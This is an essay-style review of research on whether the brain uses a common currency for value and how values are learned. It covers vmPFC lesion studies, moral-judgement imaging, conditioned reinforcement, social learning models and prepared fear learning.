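Many neuroscientists think the brain converts the value of very different things into a *common currency*, a single scale on which it can compare them. They point to scans in which the same regions respond to many kinds of reward. According to *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023), which questions the idea, activity in the vmPFC, the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex and the striatum varies with the value of money, smells, tastes, attractive faces and beautiful scenery. When people traded money against attractive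 faces, activity towards the back of the vmPFC also varied with their exchange rate between the two.

Researchers can use a special kind of auction to get volunteers to reveal how much they value something. The volunteer names the most they would pay for a snack, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than the bid, the volunteer buys the snack at that price. Bidding low can't make the snack cheaper and may lose the volunteer a bargain, so it is best to bid what the snack is worth to them. *Economic value in the Brain* (Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues, 2023) pooled scanning studies that used this auction. Higher bids went with more activity in the vmPFC, the lower part of the striatum, the insula and parts of the lateral frontal cortex.

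The most recent meta-analysis, *A meta-analysis of neural systems underlying delay discounting* (2026), covers choices between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. Responses to value were most consistent in the striatum, where 62.5 per cent of the studies reported a peak within 10 millimetres of the same point, which is good agreement for brain imaging. The vmPFC also responded to value. The analysis doesn't compare food or money with other people's company, so it can't show that the brain values them on the same scale.

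In *The impact of sociality and affective valence on brain activation*, Atzil, Satpute and colleagues pooled 493 studies with 7,801 participants to compare pleasant and unpleasant experiences with and without other people. Social and non-social experiences activated overlapping regions involved in controlling the body's internal state. Social experiences also activated more of the cortex, in areas that earlier research had linked to abstraction and prediction, but the researchers found no circuit specific to them.

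Martinez-Saito and Gorina (2022), in *Learning under social versus nonsocial uncertainty*, asked the same question about learning. They collected 28 experiments in which people learned by watching or dealing with others, and 31 that involved no other people. All had matched brain activity to a prediction error. Activity in the striatum was linked to both social and non-social errors. Using a method that compares only the locations of activity peaks, they found no region that responded more to one kind of error than the other. Using a second method that also takes into account the strength of each peak, they found one small area in the right lateral frontal cortex that responded more to social errors.

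Martinez-Saito and Gorina propose that the brain is organised like an hourglass. Perception at one end and action at the other are specialised, while value passes through a shared narrow part in the middle. This would suit a general learning rule well, because the rule could work on values regardless of what was being valued. However, they included only experiments in which people learned a single quantity, such as how trustworthy a partner was. Of all social tasks, these most resemble learning about juice, so the selection may have made overlap more likely.

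Overlap in a scan is also limited evidence for a common currency, because a single voxel could contain one set of neurons that responds to money and another that responds to praise. *A Common Neural Account for Social and Nonsocial Decisions* (2022) found some separation even at the scale of a scan, with social choices activating areas further back in the medial frontal cortex and non-social choices activating areas further forward.

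Even if the same neurons responded to money and social rewards, they might not represent them on the same scale. Suppose £5 is the most a woman would pay for an hour with a friend. If the brain uses a common currency, the £5 and the hour should produce the same level of activity. The experiments on exchange rates come closest to testing this, but most studies show only that activity rises with value within each kind of reward.

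Scans of healthy people also can't show whether a region is necessary. The vmPFC might calculate values, or it might just register values that other regions have calculated. To find out, researchers need to study people whose vmPFC is damaged.

### Learning to reward a stranger

People with damage confined to the vmPFC are rare, and most earlier studies had fewer than ten. In *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others*, Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues (2025) compared 28 such patients with 21 patients who had damage elsewhere in the brain and 124 healthy people. Nearly all of the 28 had survived a bleed on the surface of the brain at least two years earlier. The three groups were similar in age, and the patients with vmPFC damage did about as well as the others on a standard test of attention and mental flexibility.

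Each participant first "met" another player. The two stood on either side of a door, unable to see each other, and waved with gloved hands. The other player was really a researcher, but no participant reported any doubts. The experimenters told participants that the other player didn't know about the possible bonus, so participants couldn't expect thanks or a favour in return.

The participant then chose repeatedly between two unfamiliar symbols. One gave 100 points 75 per cent of the time, the other 25 per cent, and the participant had to learn which was which. In some blocks the points became money for the participant, in others they became money for the other player, and in the rest they were worth nothing. The participant made 48 choices in each of these three conditions, with new symbols in every block. The blocks with worthless points measured how well a person learned about symbols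 when no money was involved.

Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) chose the better symbol 57 per cent of the time when the points went to another person. This was not significantly better than guessing. They did better when the points went to no one, so they could still learn this kind of task.

Gueguen and colleagues then fitted 13 mathematical models to the choices. The best one used the prediction-error rule with six learning rates, two for each recipient. One of each pair applied when the outcome was at least as good as expected, and the other when it was worse. A seventh number described how consistently the person chose the symbol with the higher value.

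| Comparison | vmPFC damage | Damage elsewhere | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for the other person, compared with no one | Lower | No significant difference | About the same |
| Accuracy for oneself, compared with no one | About the same | Higher | Higher |
| Learning rate after good outcomes for the other person, compared with no one | Lower | About the same | Higher |
| Learning rate after good outcomes for oneself, compared with no one | About the same | No significant difference | Higher |
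| Learning rate after bad outcomes for the other person, compared with oneself | Higher | No significant difference | About the same |

A short calculation explains why these changes make learning worse. Count a payment as 1 and no payment as 0, and let p be the chance of a payment. A payment raises the symbol's value V by α₊ × (1 − V), and a missing payment lowers it by α₋ × V. On average the value stops moving when the upward and downward steps balance:

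V = pα₊ ÷ (pα₊ + (1 − p)α₋)

If the two learning rates are equal, the better symbol's value settles around 0.75 and the worse one's around 0.25, a gap of 0.5. With illustrative rates of 0.1 for α₊ and 0.5 for α₋, the values settle around 0.38 and 0.06, and the gap shrinks to about 0.31. The learner still prefers the better symbol but chooses it less reliably. Each block had only 16 choices, so a low learning rate after payments would also make it harder for the learner to reach these values before the block ended.

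A neurologist traced each patient's damage onto a standard brain to find out which part of the vmPFC mattered. For every voxel that was damaged in at least five patients, the researchers tested whether damage there was associated with a change in the learning rates. The clearest result was in the *subgenual anterior cingulate cortex*, a small area at the back of the vmPFC. Patients with damage there learned less from good outcomes for the other person than from those for themselves or for no one. An earlier scanning study had found that activity in nearly the same place tracked prediction errors when people played for someone else, but not when they played for themselves.

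People with damage to the subgenual area, or to the anterior cingulate gyrus above it, also tended to learn more strongly from bad outcomes for the other person than for themselves. Similarly, monkeys with damage to the anterior cingulate can no longer learn to reward another monkey rather than no one.

### Specialised tissue and a shared rule

The same form of model fitted all three groups best. The patients' choices still followed a prediction-error rule, with different learning rates depending on who received the money. So Gueguen and colleagues have good evidence that some tissue is specialised for learning on behalf of others, but no evidence that it runs a separate algorithm. An evolutionary psychologist could fairly reply that almost all the candidate models were versions of the prediction-error rule, so the comparison could not have detected a very different procedure for learning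 about others.

The patients did worse when playing for a stranger than when playing for no one. If they had only been indifferent to a stranger's money, they should have done equally well in both cases. Something about playing for another person seems to have interfered with their learning, but the experiment doesn't show what it was.

Besides impairing learning for others, vmPFC damage removed an advantage seen in both comparison groups, who were more accurate when playing for themselves than for no one. Points earned for no one never became money, so Gueguen and colleagues suggest that the vmPFC may normally give extra weight to real rewards over hypothetical ones. The evidence for this second effect is weaker than the evidence about learning for others, because the patients' learning rates for themselves and for no one did not distinguish them from people with damage elsewhere.

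The damage maps are less precise than they look. Bleeds tend to destroy the same groups of neighbouring voxels, which can shift the apparent location of a function. The researchers also mirrored every patient's damage onto both sides of the brain to gain statistical power, so they can't tell whether the left or right side matters more. Few patients had damage reaching the striatum, so its role remained untested. When the researchers looked at learning for the other person without subtracting another condition, they used a looser statistical threshold than in the main analysis.

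The patients had lost the tissue as adults, after decades of dealing with other people, so the experiment can't show whether the specialisation was inborn. They were also learning for an anonymous stranger who stood to gain no more than £5, whereas the six-year-old wants approval from a particular friend. A patient who learns badly for a stranger might still learn well for a friend.

### Learning by watching

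Gueguen and colleagues studied people acting for someone else. People also learn what is worth having by watching others. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* (Morishita and Suzuki, 2026) reviews evidence that people do this in two ways, which depend on different parts of the frontal cortex.

Suppose a boy watches a classmate choose one of two vending machines. If the classmate gets a good snack, the boy can raise his own estimate of that machine. His prediction error is the difference between the classmate's reward and the reward he expected the classmate to get. Scans consistently link this error to the vmPFC. An earlier meta-analysis also found that the vmPFC responded to reward whether the person in the scanner or someone else received it.

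The boy can also learn when he can't see what comes out of the machine. If he expected the classmate to choose the left machine and the classmate chose the right one, he can correct his prediction and perhaps copy the choice. His prediction error is about an action rather than a reward, and scans usually link this kind of error to the lateral frontal cortex.

In both cases the learner compares what happened with what they expected, so the calculation is similar but the inputs differ. Other regions help determine which kind of learning a person relies on. Disrupting the upper part of the medial frontal cortex with magnetic pulses changed how much the other person's predictability affected people's copying.

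The evidence about the striatum is less clear. Some studies found that its activity followed errors about other people's rewards, but the earlier meta-analysis did not. That result fits rather badly with the hourglass proposal, in which the striatum updates every kind of value. But the two meta-analyses included different kinds of experiment, and Martinez-Saito and Gorina counted learning whom to trust as well as learning from what others receive. Morishita and Suzuki consider it unresolved whether people have special mechanisms for deciding when and whom to copy.

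### Is any region specific to moral judgement?

When people judge whether an action is wrong, the medial frontal cortex and the *temporoparietal junction* are active in study after study. The temporoparietal junction, towards the back of the brain where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, also responds when people think about others' beliefs.

Fu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Moral Judgment in Dilemma Versus Non‐Dilemma Contexts*, combined the results of 50 articles. In 22 of them, people faced dilemmas in which every option broke some moral principle. In the other 28, people considered simpler cases, such as killing someone for money. Both kinds of task activated the medial frontal cortex and the temporoparietal junction. Dilemmas involved the temporoparietal junction and the upper medial frontal cortex more strongly, while the simpler cases involved the vmPFC more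 strongly.

Fu and colleagues suggest that dilemmas require more thought about conflict and other people's minds, whereas clear cases depend more on quick feelings. But all the dilemmas were about something bad, and many of the clear cases were about good deeds, so some of the difference may come from the content. They also used a fairly lenient threshold when they compared the two kinds of task directly.

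A brain region that responds to moral questions may be responding to the people or emotions in them, or to how hard they are to read. Zhu, Grueschow and colleagues (2026), in *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation*, point out that published experiments disagree. Some found stronger activity in the medial frontal cortex and the temporoparietal junction for moral questions than for factual or grammatical ones, and others found the reverse in the same regions.

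Zhu and colleagues tried to remove these differences by using the same pictures for both tasks. In some blocks, volunteers chose which of two pictures showed the more serious moral violation. In others, they chose which picture covered more of the background. The researchers measured how hard each choice was by its conflict:

conflict = 100% − difference between the two pictures

If a volunteer had rated one violation at 90 per cent and the other at 30, the conflict was 40 per cent. Ratings of 60 and 50 made the choice much harder, with a conflict of 90 per cent. The researchers calculated conflict over size in the same way, from the areas the pictures covered.

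One model described both kinds of choice well. In this model, noisy evidence for each option builds up to a fixed threshold, more slowly when there is more conflict. But the two kinds of conflict produced different patterns of brain activity. In some areas, including the temporoparietal junction, activity rose with one kind of conflict and fell with the other. Zhu and colleagues conclude that moral choice has its own neural mechanisms, as we would expect if group life had shaped the brain.

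This elegant experiment shows less than that about morality. People have to think about what someone did to someone else to judge which violation is worse, but not to judge size. The activity may therefore be specific to social thinking rather than to morality. Neither task was about what the volunteers wanted, so the experiment also doesn't test whether moral and material values share a common currency.

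Ugazio, Grueschow and colleagues (2021), in *Neuro-computational foundations of moral preferences*, compared how people value money and how they value lives. Twenty-five students chose between 20 Swiss francs today and up to 120 francs after a delay of up to 180 days. They also decided whether to end a coma patient's life support so that the organs could save up to ten other people. The patient's past ranged from no criminal record to serial killing. The researchers expected a criminal record to reduce the value participants placed on a life much as a delay reduces the value of money, so they fitted the same form of equation to both sets of choices.

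The equation fitted well, but brain activity differed between the two tasks. The value of the delayed money correlated with activity in the medial frontal cortex. In the moral task, the value of saving the larger group correlated with activity in the insula and the anterior cingulate. Activity in the right temporoparietal junction rose as that value fell, so Ugazio and colleagues interpret it as a signal of the value of not harming the patient. They found no region that represented both moral and financial value. They also found no correlation between how steeply students discounted money and how steeply they discounted lives, although a study of 25 people could easily have missed a moderate one.

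This is the best evidence here against a single currency for all values. Ugazio and colleagues claim only that these regions respond more to the value of lives than to the value of money. The tasks also differed in that only one involved other people and medicine. The signals for saving the larger group were not significantly stronger than those for money in the same regions, so part of the moral calculation may be general. Other studies find activity in the vmPFC when people have to trade a moral good against money, as when they give to charity. The brain may calculate the two values separately and bring them together only when it has to compare them.

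Zhu and colleagues and Ugazio and colleagues both found that the same model fit two kinds of choice, though the two kinds involved different brain tissue. Gueguen and colleagues similarly found that one form of model fit choices for different recipients. But in both moral studies, the researchers gave the moral task the same structure as the task they compared it with. The good fit shows that people can make moral choices in this way when an experiment presents them as a comparison of two quantities. It is weaker evidence about the six-year-old who feels that cheating is wrong without comparing anything.

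*Distinct neural networks of task engagement and choice response* (Ambrase, Müller and colleagues, 2024) compared moral choices with gambles and guesses across many studies. Moral information activated a network involved in social thinking, while risk and uncertainty activated networks for attention and for detecting what is important. None of these studies identifies a region that responds only to morality. A review quoted in *Intelligence and Moral Development* (2025) similarly argues that moral judgement uses many areas with general functions, such as working out what someone intended or what an action will cause.

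### Damage in infancy

Adults with vmPFC damage become more willing to accept harming one person to save several, according to earlier studies that Ambrase and colleagues summarise. They also gamble badly. But these patients had already learned their society's moral rules before the damage, and many can still explain them, so damage in infancy is a better test of whether the region is needed to acquire moral values.

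In 1999, Steven Anderson, Antonio Damasio and colleagues described two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. Both had normal basic intellectual abilities but behaved very badly towards other people, and neither punishment nor treatment had helped. They also reasoned poorly about social and moral problems, unlike most patients injured as adults. The researchers concluded that the early damage had prevented the two from learning moral rules. In 2014, Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues found that people with early vmPFC damage were unusually ready to approve of breaking moral rules for their own benefit.

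A general problem with learning from consequences could explain these cases without an inborn moral mechanism in the frontal cortex. Anderson and colleagues' two patients also ignored the future consequences of their choices in a card game for money, and their bodies did not respond normally to the prospect of a penalty. A child who doesn't learn from punishment will have trouble learning both that stealing is wrong and which cards lose money. Two patients is also a very small sample, and early brain damage can disrupt the development of regions that the injury did not reach.

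### Psychopathy

People with psychopathy feel little remorse or concern for others and often manipulate them, though many are intelligent. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes argues that social drives are separate from intelligence, using the example of what he calls high-functioning sociopaths, a couple of whom he has known well. They understood science, language and other people, and could carry out elaborate plans. They could also have answered quiz questions about what is honourable or just, but this knowledge didn't motivate them. He thinks they had some social instincts, because they were more interested in manipulating people than toys, but very different ones from most people's.

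Byrnes relies here on people he knows and offers no brain data. Still, his limited conclusion is reasonable, because even one clever person without remorse shows that high intelligence doesn't require remorse. The conclusion also fits the results from patients with vmPFC damage, who learned badly on a stranger's behalf but did as well as other people on a test of attention and mental flexibility.

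Those patients also show why the argument can't establish where social drives come from. Their damage was in the cortex, which belongs to Byrnes's learning subsystem, but he locates the drives in the steering subsystem. He also mentions SM, a woman who more or less lacks negative social emotions and has no amygdala, which is also part of the learning subsystem. So damage to a learning region can greatly change a person's social motivation, even if every inborn drive is intact.

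Brain scans of people with psychopathy have not settled the matter, because the findings have replicated poorly. Researchers have often reported that the amygdala or parts of the frontal cortex are smaller or less active than usual. In 2021, Jarkko Jalava and colleagues compared reviews of brain structure in psychopathy with the original studies. Negative results made up a smaller share of the findings in the reviews than in the studies, which made the abnormalities look more consistent than they were. A year later, Philip Deming and colleagues reviewed scans of the amygdala, the region most often featured in theories of psychopathy, and concluded that the findings were of questionable reproducibility.

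Most of these studies scanned adults, many of them prisoners with histories of drug use or violence, which can also affect the brain. Even a difference that replicated perfectly could have several causes. A man might have an unusual amygdala because he was born with weak social drives and so learned little about other people's distress, or because he has ordinary drives but learns poorly from them. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to measure how young children respond to other people's distress, then follow how they learn from praise, punishment and other people's feelings as they grow up.

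## Behavioural experiments on acquiring values by reward learning

A six-year-old may want her friend's approval because it brings snacks and company, or for its own sake. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025) calls the first a means and the second an end. Opening a fridge to get chocolate is a means, because someone who knows the fridge is empty won't open it. Rigoli accepts that people are born with some ends, such as food, water and the avoidance of pain. Social contact and curiosity are probably innate ends too, because very young children in every culture studied seek closeness with adults, and often explore when it brings them nothing else. It is harder to explain how something that starts out neutral, such as money or a school grade, could become an end through learning, which would make it an acquired incentive.

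### Working for a signal after the reward has gone bad

In the usual experiment, rats see a light come on and then receive food, many times. Next, the experimenter gives them a lever that turns on the light but never delivers food, and they press it repeatedly. Psychologists call this *conditioned reinforcement*. The rats may not value the light for its own sake, though, because they may press in the hope of food.

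*Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement* (Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues, 2005) tested whether rats want a cue only for the reward it predicts. The rats first learned that a cue meant sugar water. The researchers then gave them the sugar with lithium chloride, a salt that makes rats ill, so that they no longer valued it. Afterwards, the rats could press a lever to produce the cue. If they had wanted the cue only for the sugar, they should have ignored the lever, but they pressed it.

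The prediction-error rule explains this. Suppose sweets have raised the value of the friend's smile to 8.75, and then the girl eats a bad batch and is sick. The rule corrects the value of a smile only when a smile occurs, and nobody smiled at her while she was ill. The next time she can earn a smile, its stored value, which researchers call a *cached value*, is still 8.75. Rigoli proposes that animals and people add cached values to the reward function they use when they plan.

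A sceptic could reply that these rats don't value the cue for its own sake and are only acting on an outdated prediction of reward. Rigoli finds this too strict, because if a reward function can be learned, it must be able to include stored values. Still, the sceptic is right to question how long such values last. Rats gradually stop working for a cue that no longer comes with any reward, whereas a woman who values honesty won't give it up after a dozen occasions on which it earns her nothing. Some of the value may survive in the rats, since other learned responses, such as salivating at a signal, often return when the animal meets the signal in a new place or after a break. Nobody has yet found out whether acquired incentives also return.

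Even the value of food depends on experience. In a 1992 experiment by Bernard Balleine, hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. Balleine then let some of them eat their fill. When the lever no longer delivered food, the full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones. They slowed down only after they had pressed the lever for food and eaten it while full.

### Value at one remove

Robert Rescorla studied *second-order conditioning*, in which an animal learns about a cue that is never paired with food itself. His rats first learned that a light meant food, then that a tone meant the light. When Rescorla made the food unattractive, the rats stopped responding to the light but kept responding to the tone, so their response to the tone depended less on the food's value.

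The result for the light seems to conflict with the sugar experiment, in which a cue kept its appeal. To explain this, Rigoli proposes that such a cue is both a means and an end, and that different tests measure different parts of its value. Some evidence from rats with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex supports this, because that region seems to store the link between a cue and its food but not the cue's own value. No one has yet spoiled the food and then tested whether rats will work for the tone.

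Whether a cue gains value also depends on the order of training. In *Preconditioned cues have no value*, Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum trained 37 rats on the same pairings in two orders. One group went through sensory preconditioning, in which they heard sound A followed by sound B before learning that B meant sugar pellets. The other group learned about the pellets first. Both groups later looked for food when they heard A, so both had connected it with the pellets. But only the group that learned about the pellets first would press a lever to hear A.

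The prediction-error rule implies this, because B can pass on value only if it already has value when the two sounds occur together. The first group's failure to press is a negative result, but those rats did press for B, so they understood how the lever worked. An animal can therefore expect something good to follow a signal without wanting the signal.

A signal can also acquire value from something that fails to happen. Rigoli sorts the possibilities into four kinds, and the evidence that the signal has become an end is much better for some than for others:

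| The signal comes with | What it becomes | Main evidence | Is it an end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Wanted | Rats press a lever for it | Yes, they still press after the food is spoiled |
| A shock | Avoided | Rats avoid a lever that produces it | Probably, because fear of a second-order signal remains after fear of the first has faded |
| No shock when one was likely | Wanted | Animals prefer options that produce it | Not yet tested |
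| No food when some was likely | Avoided | Pigeons prefer a food signal alone to the same signal with this one added | Not yet tested |

Rigoli suggests that animals evolved to pursue signals of food and safety, even though only food and safety themselves help them survive, because it saves effort. A chess player can't work through every line to checkmate and does better by trying to win a piece, and a hunter faces problems at least as complicated. Treating a reliable signal as worth having in itself makes planning manageable, but it means animals sometimes pursue a signal that no longer predicts food or safety.

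All of these signals were lights and sounds. Rigoli acknowledges that nobody has shown how "being generous" or "respecting tradition" could become an end in itself in the same way. One possibility, plausible but still a guess, is that a man whose family praised him for attending services, wearing traditional clothes and obeying his parents infers what these have in common, then pursues it in situations his family never considered.

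### Wanting what other people want

In the 1960s, Albert Bandura and colleagues showed that children who had watched an adult attack a doll were more likely to attack it themselves, even if nobody had rewarded the adult. Some copying is automatic, and some is a way to make friends. Rigoli thinks neither explains why a child would copy an adult's goal while alone in a room. The child may have worked out what the adult wanted and started to want it too. Rigoli calls this *imitative incentive learning*. It differs from conditioned reinforcement because the new goal doesn't have to be paired with anything the learner already likes.

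Most of the obvious evidence has another explanation. In one study, people tried harder to earn money after reading about someone who was pursuing it, but only if they were already keen on money. In another, people chose between small early payments and larger late ones for a partner, and their own preferences moved towards the partner's. But they were told after each choice what the partner preferred, which may have worked as praise or criticism.

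The best evidence comes from a 2008 experiment in which Douglas Greer and Jessica Singer-Dudek gave children aged three to five a plastic disc whenever they answered correctly. At first, the children's answers didn't improve. The children then saw other children receive discs, but couldn't see what those children had done to earn them. Afterwards, receiving discs did improve their performance.

Rigoli concludes that the children had come to value the discs as an end in themselves, because they had never exchanged them for anything or received them along with a treat. This conclusion may be premature, because a four-year-old who sees others collecting discs could reasonably suspect that discs are good for something. Children may also dislike being left out, in which case a disc is a means to being like the others. An experimenter could test the first possibility by letting the children find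 out that the discs cannot be exchanged for anything and seeing whether they still work to get them. The second is harder to exclude, because wanting what others have is a good candidate for an inborn drive.

### Learning whom to copy

Anyone who learns from others must choose whom to follow. Researchers on cultural evolution have described at least 26 strategies, such as copying the majority or copying successful people, and their models usually treat each as a fixed rule for a particular kind of situation. Schultner, Molleman and Lindström (2025), in *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, argue that people learn many of these strategies from rewards. In their *social feature learning model*, the value of an option is a weighted sum of its features, some of which concern other people:

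value of an option = (s_colour × w_colour) + (s_others × w_others)

Here each s describes the option, and each w is a weight that the learner has acquired. After a choice, the learner corrects every weight by the same prediction error:

new weight = old weight + α × (reward − value of the chosen option) × s

Suppose a woman chooses a blue square that 80 per cent of other people also chose, and receives a reward of 1. Let s_colour be 1 and s_others be the share of people who chose the square minus the share who didn't, which is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Schultner and colleagues illustrate their equation with the plain share, 0.8, but this scale makes the effect of an unpopular choice easier to follow. If both weights start at 0, the error is 1. With a learning rate α of 0.2, the weight for blue rises to 0.2 and the weight for others' choices to 0.2 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.12.

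She now has to choose between green and orange, which she has never seen. Colour can't help her, but if 80 per cent of people chose green, its value is 0.6 × 0.12 = 0.072, compared with −0.072 for orange. The model turns this gap into a probability:

chance of choosing green = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gap ÷ β))

The number β sets how random her choices are. If β is 0.1, she follows the majority 81 per cent of the time after one lucky choice. The table also includes cases where the blue square was the minority's choice, and cases where she began with some trust in majorities.

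| Starting weight on others' choices | Whose choice the blue square was | Weight after it paid | Chance of following the majority with new colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The majority's | 0.12 | 81% |
| 0 | The minority's | −0.12 | 19% |
| 0.1 | The majority's | 0.21 | 93% |
| 0.1 | The minority's | −0.03 | 42% |

Schultner and colleagues tested the model in six online experiments with 1,941 people. In the first, 285 people chose between two colours 50 times. One colour paid 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. The screen also showed computer-generated choices presented as those of 100 earlier participants. For some participants the majority favoured the better colour, and for the others it favoured the worse one. Everyone then faced two new colours that paid equally often. On the first of these choices, 92 per cent of those who had seen the majority favour the better colour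 followed the majority, compared with 30 per cent of those who had seen it favour the worse one.

In further experiments, people learned in the same way to use or avoid information about others' winnings. When only one of the two kinds of information had been useful, they relied on that one. With four options instead of two, 73 per cent of those who had learned to trust the majority chose the majority's favourite option, compared with 14 per cent of those who had learned to distrust it. What people learned also affected a different task, in which they estimated how many items were on a screen, saw somebody else's estimate and could revise their own. Those for whom the majority had been right in the colour game moved further towards the other person's answer, with a median shift of 0.36 against 0.27.

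These experiments refute the idea that people have a fixed tendency to follow the crowd, but they don't rule out a specialised mechanism, which could also learn from experience. The sixth experiment, with 309 people, is more informative because it tests whether the same mechanism underlies learning about people and learning about colours. If the two share a prediction error, they should compete, as in blocking. The better others' choices predict the reward, the less error is left for learning about the colour.

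Each participant learned about one pair of colours without social information and another pair with helpful information about others' choices. They chose the better colour equally often for both pairs. The researchers then removed the social information and asked people to choose between the better colours from each pair, which had been rewarded equally often. People preferred the one they had learned about without social information. Between the two worse colours, they preferred the one that had come with social information, as the model predicts, although this effect was weaker. A model with separate learning rates for social and non-social features fitted no better than one with a single rate.

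This is good evidence that the two kinds of learning interact, and reasonable evidence that they share a rule. Limited attention might also produce some of this pattern, since people studying the crowd have less left for the colours.

### The starting bias and what it concedes

The version of the model that generally fitted best adds a starting weight on others' choices, which allows for people favouring the majority before they have learned anything in the experiment. The results suggest why this helped, since 92 per cent is 42 points above an even split while 30 per cent is only 20 points below, and the last two rows of the table are skewed in the same direction.

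Participants in that experiment were 28 on average and had seen many majorities turn out to be right, so they could have learned the bias, but it could also be inborn. Schultner and colleagues accept this, and say natural selection may have shaped both the starting weights and how people process social features. An evolutionary psychologist could therefore accept their learning rule unchanged and argue that the specialised content lies in what the rule starts with.

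Their simulations show that individuals could learn to copy the majority without an inborn bias to do so. Simulated individuals started with no knowledge and learned to copy the majority, less when the environment changed quickly and more when a wrong choice could kill them. But the simulation gave them the share of others choosing each option as a number. A toddler has to notice who is doing what and how it turns out for them, and may well have inborn help with that.

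The experiments are also better evidence about how people learn whom to trust than about whether they come to value agreement for itself. Someone who has earned money by following the majority probably keeps following it because they expect to earn more. Nobody has yet run the equivalent of the spoiled-sugar test, in which people would learn to follow the majority for money and then make choices with no money at stake.

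### Training people to care

Learning to be glad when someone else is happy comes closer to acquiring a value. Yi Zhang, Leor Hackel and colleagues studied this in four online experiments with 1,500 American adults, published in 2025 as *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior*. They proposed that if another person's happiness regularly predicts a reward for me, I will start to find that person's happiness rewarding.

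Wachtel's *How the Brain Learns to Care* describes an experiment in which participants watched a cartoon character have good and bad moments, such as playing with a dog or falling off a bicycle. After each scene, a number on the screen showed whether the participant had gained or lost. Some participants gained from the character's good moments and lost from the bad ones, while for others it was the reverse. The participants then saw the character in new scenes that had no effect on their winnings. Those who had gained from the character's happiness reported more empathy, and they worked harder for rewards while looking at the character's positive emotions.

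In the last experiment, participants chose gift cards for the character, knowing which ones the character would like. Sometimes the kinder choice meant losing points. People who had learned to benefit from the character's happiness were more likely to make that choice, or took longer to decide against it.

The choices that involved giving up points matter most, because a person who cared about the character's happiness only as a sign of coming winnings had no reason to give up points for it. In this respect, the experiment resembles the one with the spoiled sugar. The training also carried over to scenes without rewards, which bears on Byrnes's objection that a brain should soon learn that a friend's pleasure isn't its own, although participants had little time to unlearn the training. Comparing the two groups alone doesn't show whether one became kinder or the other colder.

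According to Wachtel, the researchers suggest that this is why empathy grows in families, classrooms and teams, where one person's success often benefits everyone. It might also partly explain the six-year-old's attachment to her friend, because they have most of their fun together. But these adults already knew what happiness was, could recognise it in a drawing and had cared about other people for decades. The rewards may have directed their existing capacity for concern towards one more character rather than created that capacity.

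Money causes a similar problem because no one is born wanting it, so these experiments used one acquired incentive to create another. B. F. Skinner thought that money, praise and good grades are especially powerful because each comes with many different rewards, but experiments have at best modestly supported this idea. Experiments that start with points and bonuses can show how values spread once a person has some, but not how few values a person could start with.

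### Some things are easier to learn to fear

In 1966, John Garcia and Robert Koelling showed that the signals rats learn to avoid depend on the outcome that follows. Their rats drank flavoured water from a tube that set off a light and a click at every lick. Some of the rats then became ill, and others received a shock. When the researchers tested the signals separately, the rats that had been ill avoided the taste but not the light and click, and the rats that had been shocked did the reverse. A single rule that learned every connection equally well would not produce this difference.

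Each signal could support learning, so neither was too faint to notice, but learning depended on which signal was paired with which outcome. Psychologists call this *prepared learning*, in which an animal learns some connections readily and others slowly. The rats are unlikely to have acquired this bias by eating bad food, because in 1982 Gemberling and Domjan reported a similar pattern in rats only a day old. These rats connected illness with a taste, and a shock with the texture under their feet.

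Experiments on acquired incentives depend on this bias. When a rat eats sugar and is then made ill by an injection of lithium chloride, it blames the sugar rather than the lever or the cage. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) used the same kind of taste aversion to make a reward less attractive to rats that had learned a sequence of actions to get it.

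Prepared learning could fit a general rule whose learning rate is set high for taste with illness and low for light with illness, but those settings would contain knowledge about food poisoning. Timing is harder to treat as a setting. Rats can learn to avoid a taste when illness follows hours later, so the brain must keep some record of the taste until then, whereas a light usually has to come within seconds or minutes of a shock. However, later research found the usual signs of learning from prediction errors in taste aversion. The aversions fade when the taste is no longer followed by illness, and rats learn little about a new taste if a familiar one already predicts the illness.

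The best-known evidence from primates comes from Michael Cook and Susan Mineka, who worked with laboratory-raised rhesus monkeys that were not afraid of snakes. In experiments published in 1989, they edited videotapes so that a frightened monkey seemed to be reacting either to a toy snake or to artificial flowers. Monkeys that watched the snake version became afraid of snakes, but those that watched the flower version did not become afraid of flowers. Monkeys also learned to fear a toy crocodile but not a toy rabbit. In later work, monkeys learned equally well about snakes and flowers when the reward was food, so the difference in fear did not arise just because snakes were easier to see.

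The monkeys still had to learn to fear snakes, so this is a good example of inborn content and learning working together. It doesn't show where in the brain the inborn content is. A crude detector for long, curved shapes, perhaps in the brainstem, could mark snakes as suspicious, and an ordinary learning rule could then produce the fear.

Evidence from people is weaker. Early studies paired pictures with mild shocks and reported that people's sweating in response to the pictures took longer to fade for snakes or spiders than for flowers or mushrooms. In 2018, Fredrik Åhs and colleagues reviewed such experiments and found that most did not support that finding. Pictures of guns pointed at the viewer can have effects similar to those of snake pictures, and natural selection can't have prepared anyone for guns. Adults know that snakes and guns are dangerous before they enter the laboratory,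 so they may expect a shock to follow. The case for prepared learning is strong for taste and illness in rats, fairly good for snakes in monkeys, and unsettled for fears in people.

### Do babies prefer helpers?

Babies have had less time to learn than adults, so a preference for kind behaviour in the first months of life would be some evidence that people are born with it. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies a wooden character with eyes that tried to climb a hill. A second character pushed the climber up, and a third pushed it down. When the babies could reach for either the second or the third character, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds chose the one that had helped.

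If that is right, it is hard to explain by reward learning alone, because the helper never did anything for the baby. Either watching someone help another would have to be rewarding from the start, or the baby would have to generalise from months of being helped by its parents.

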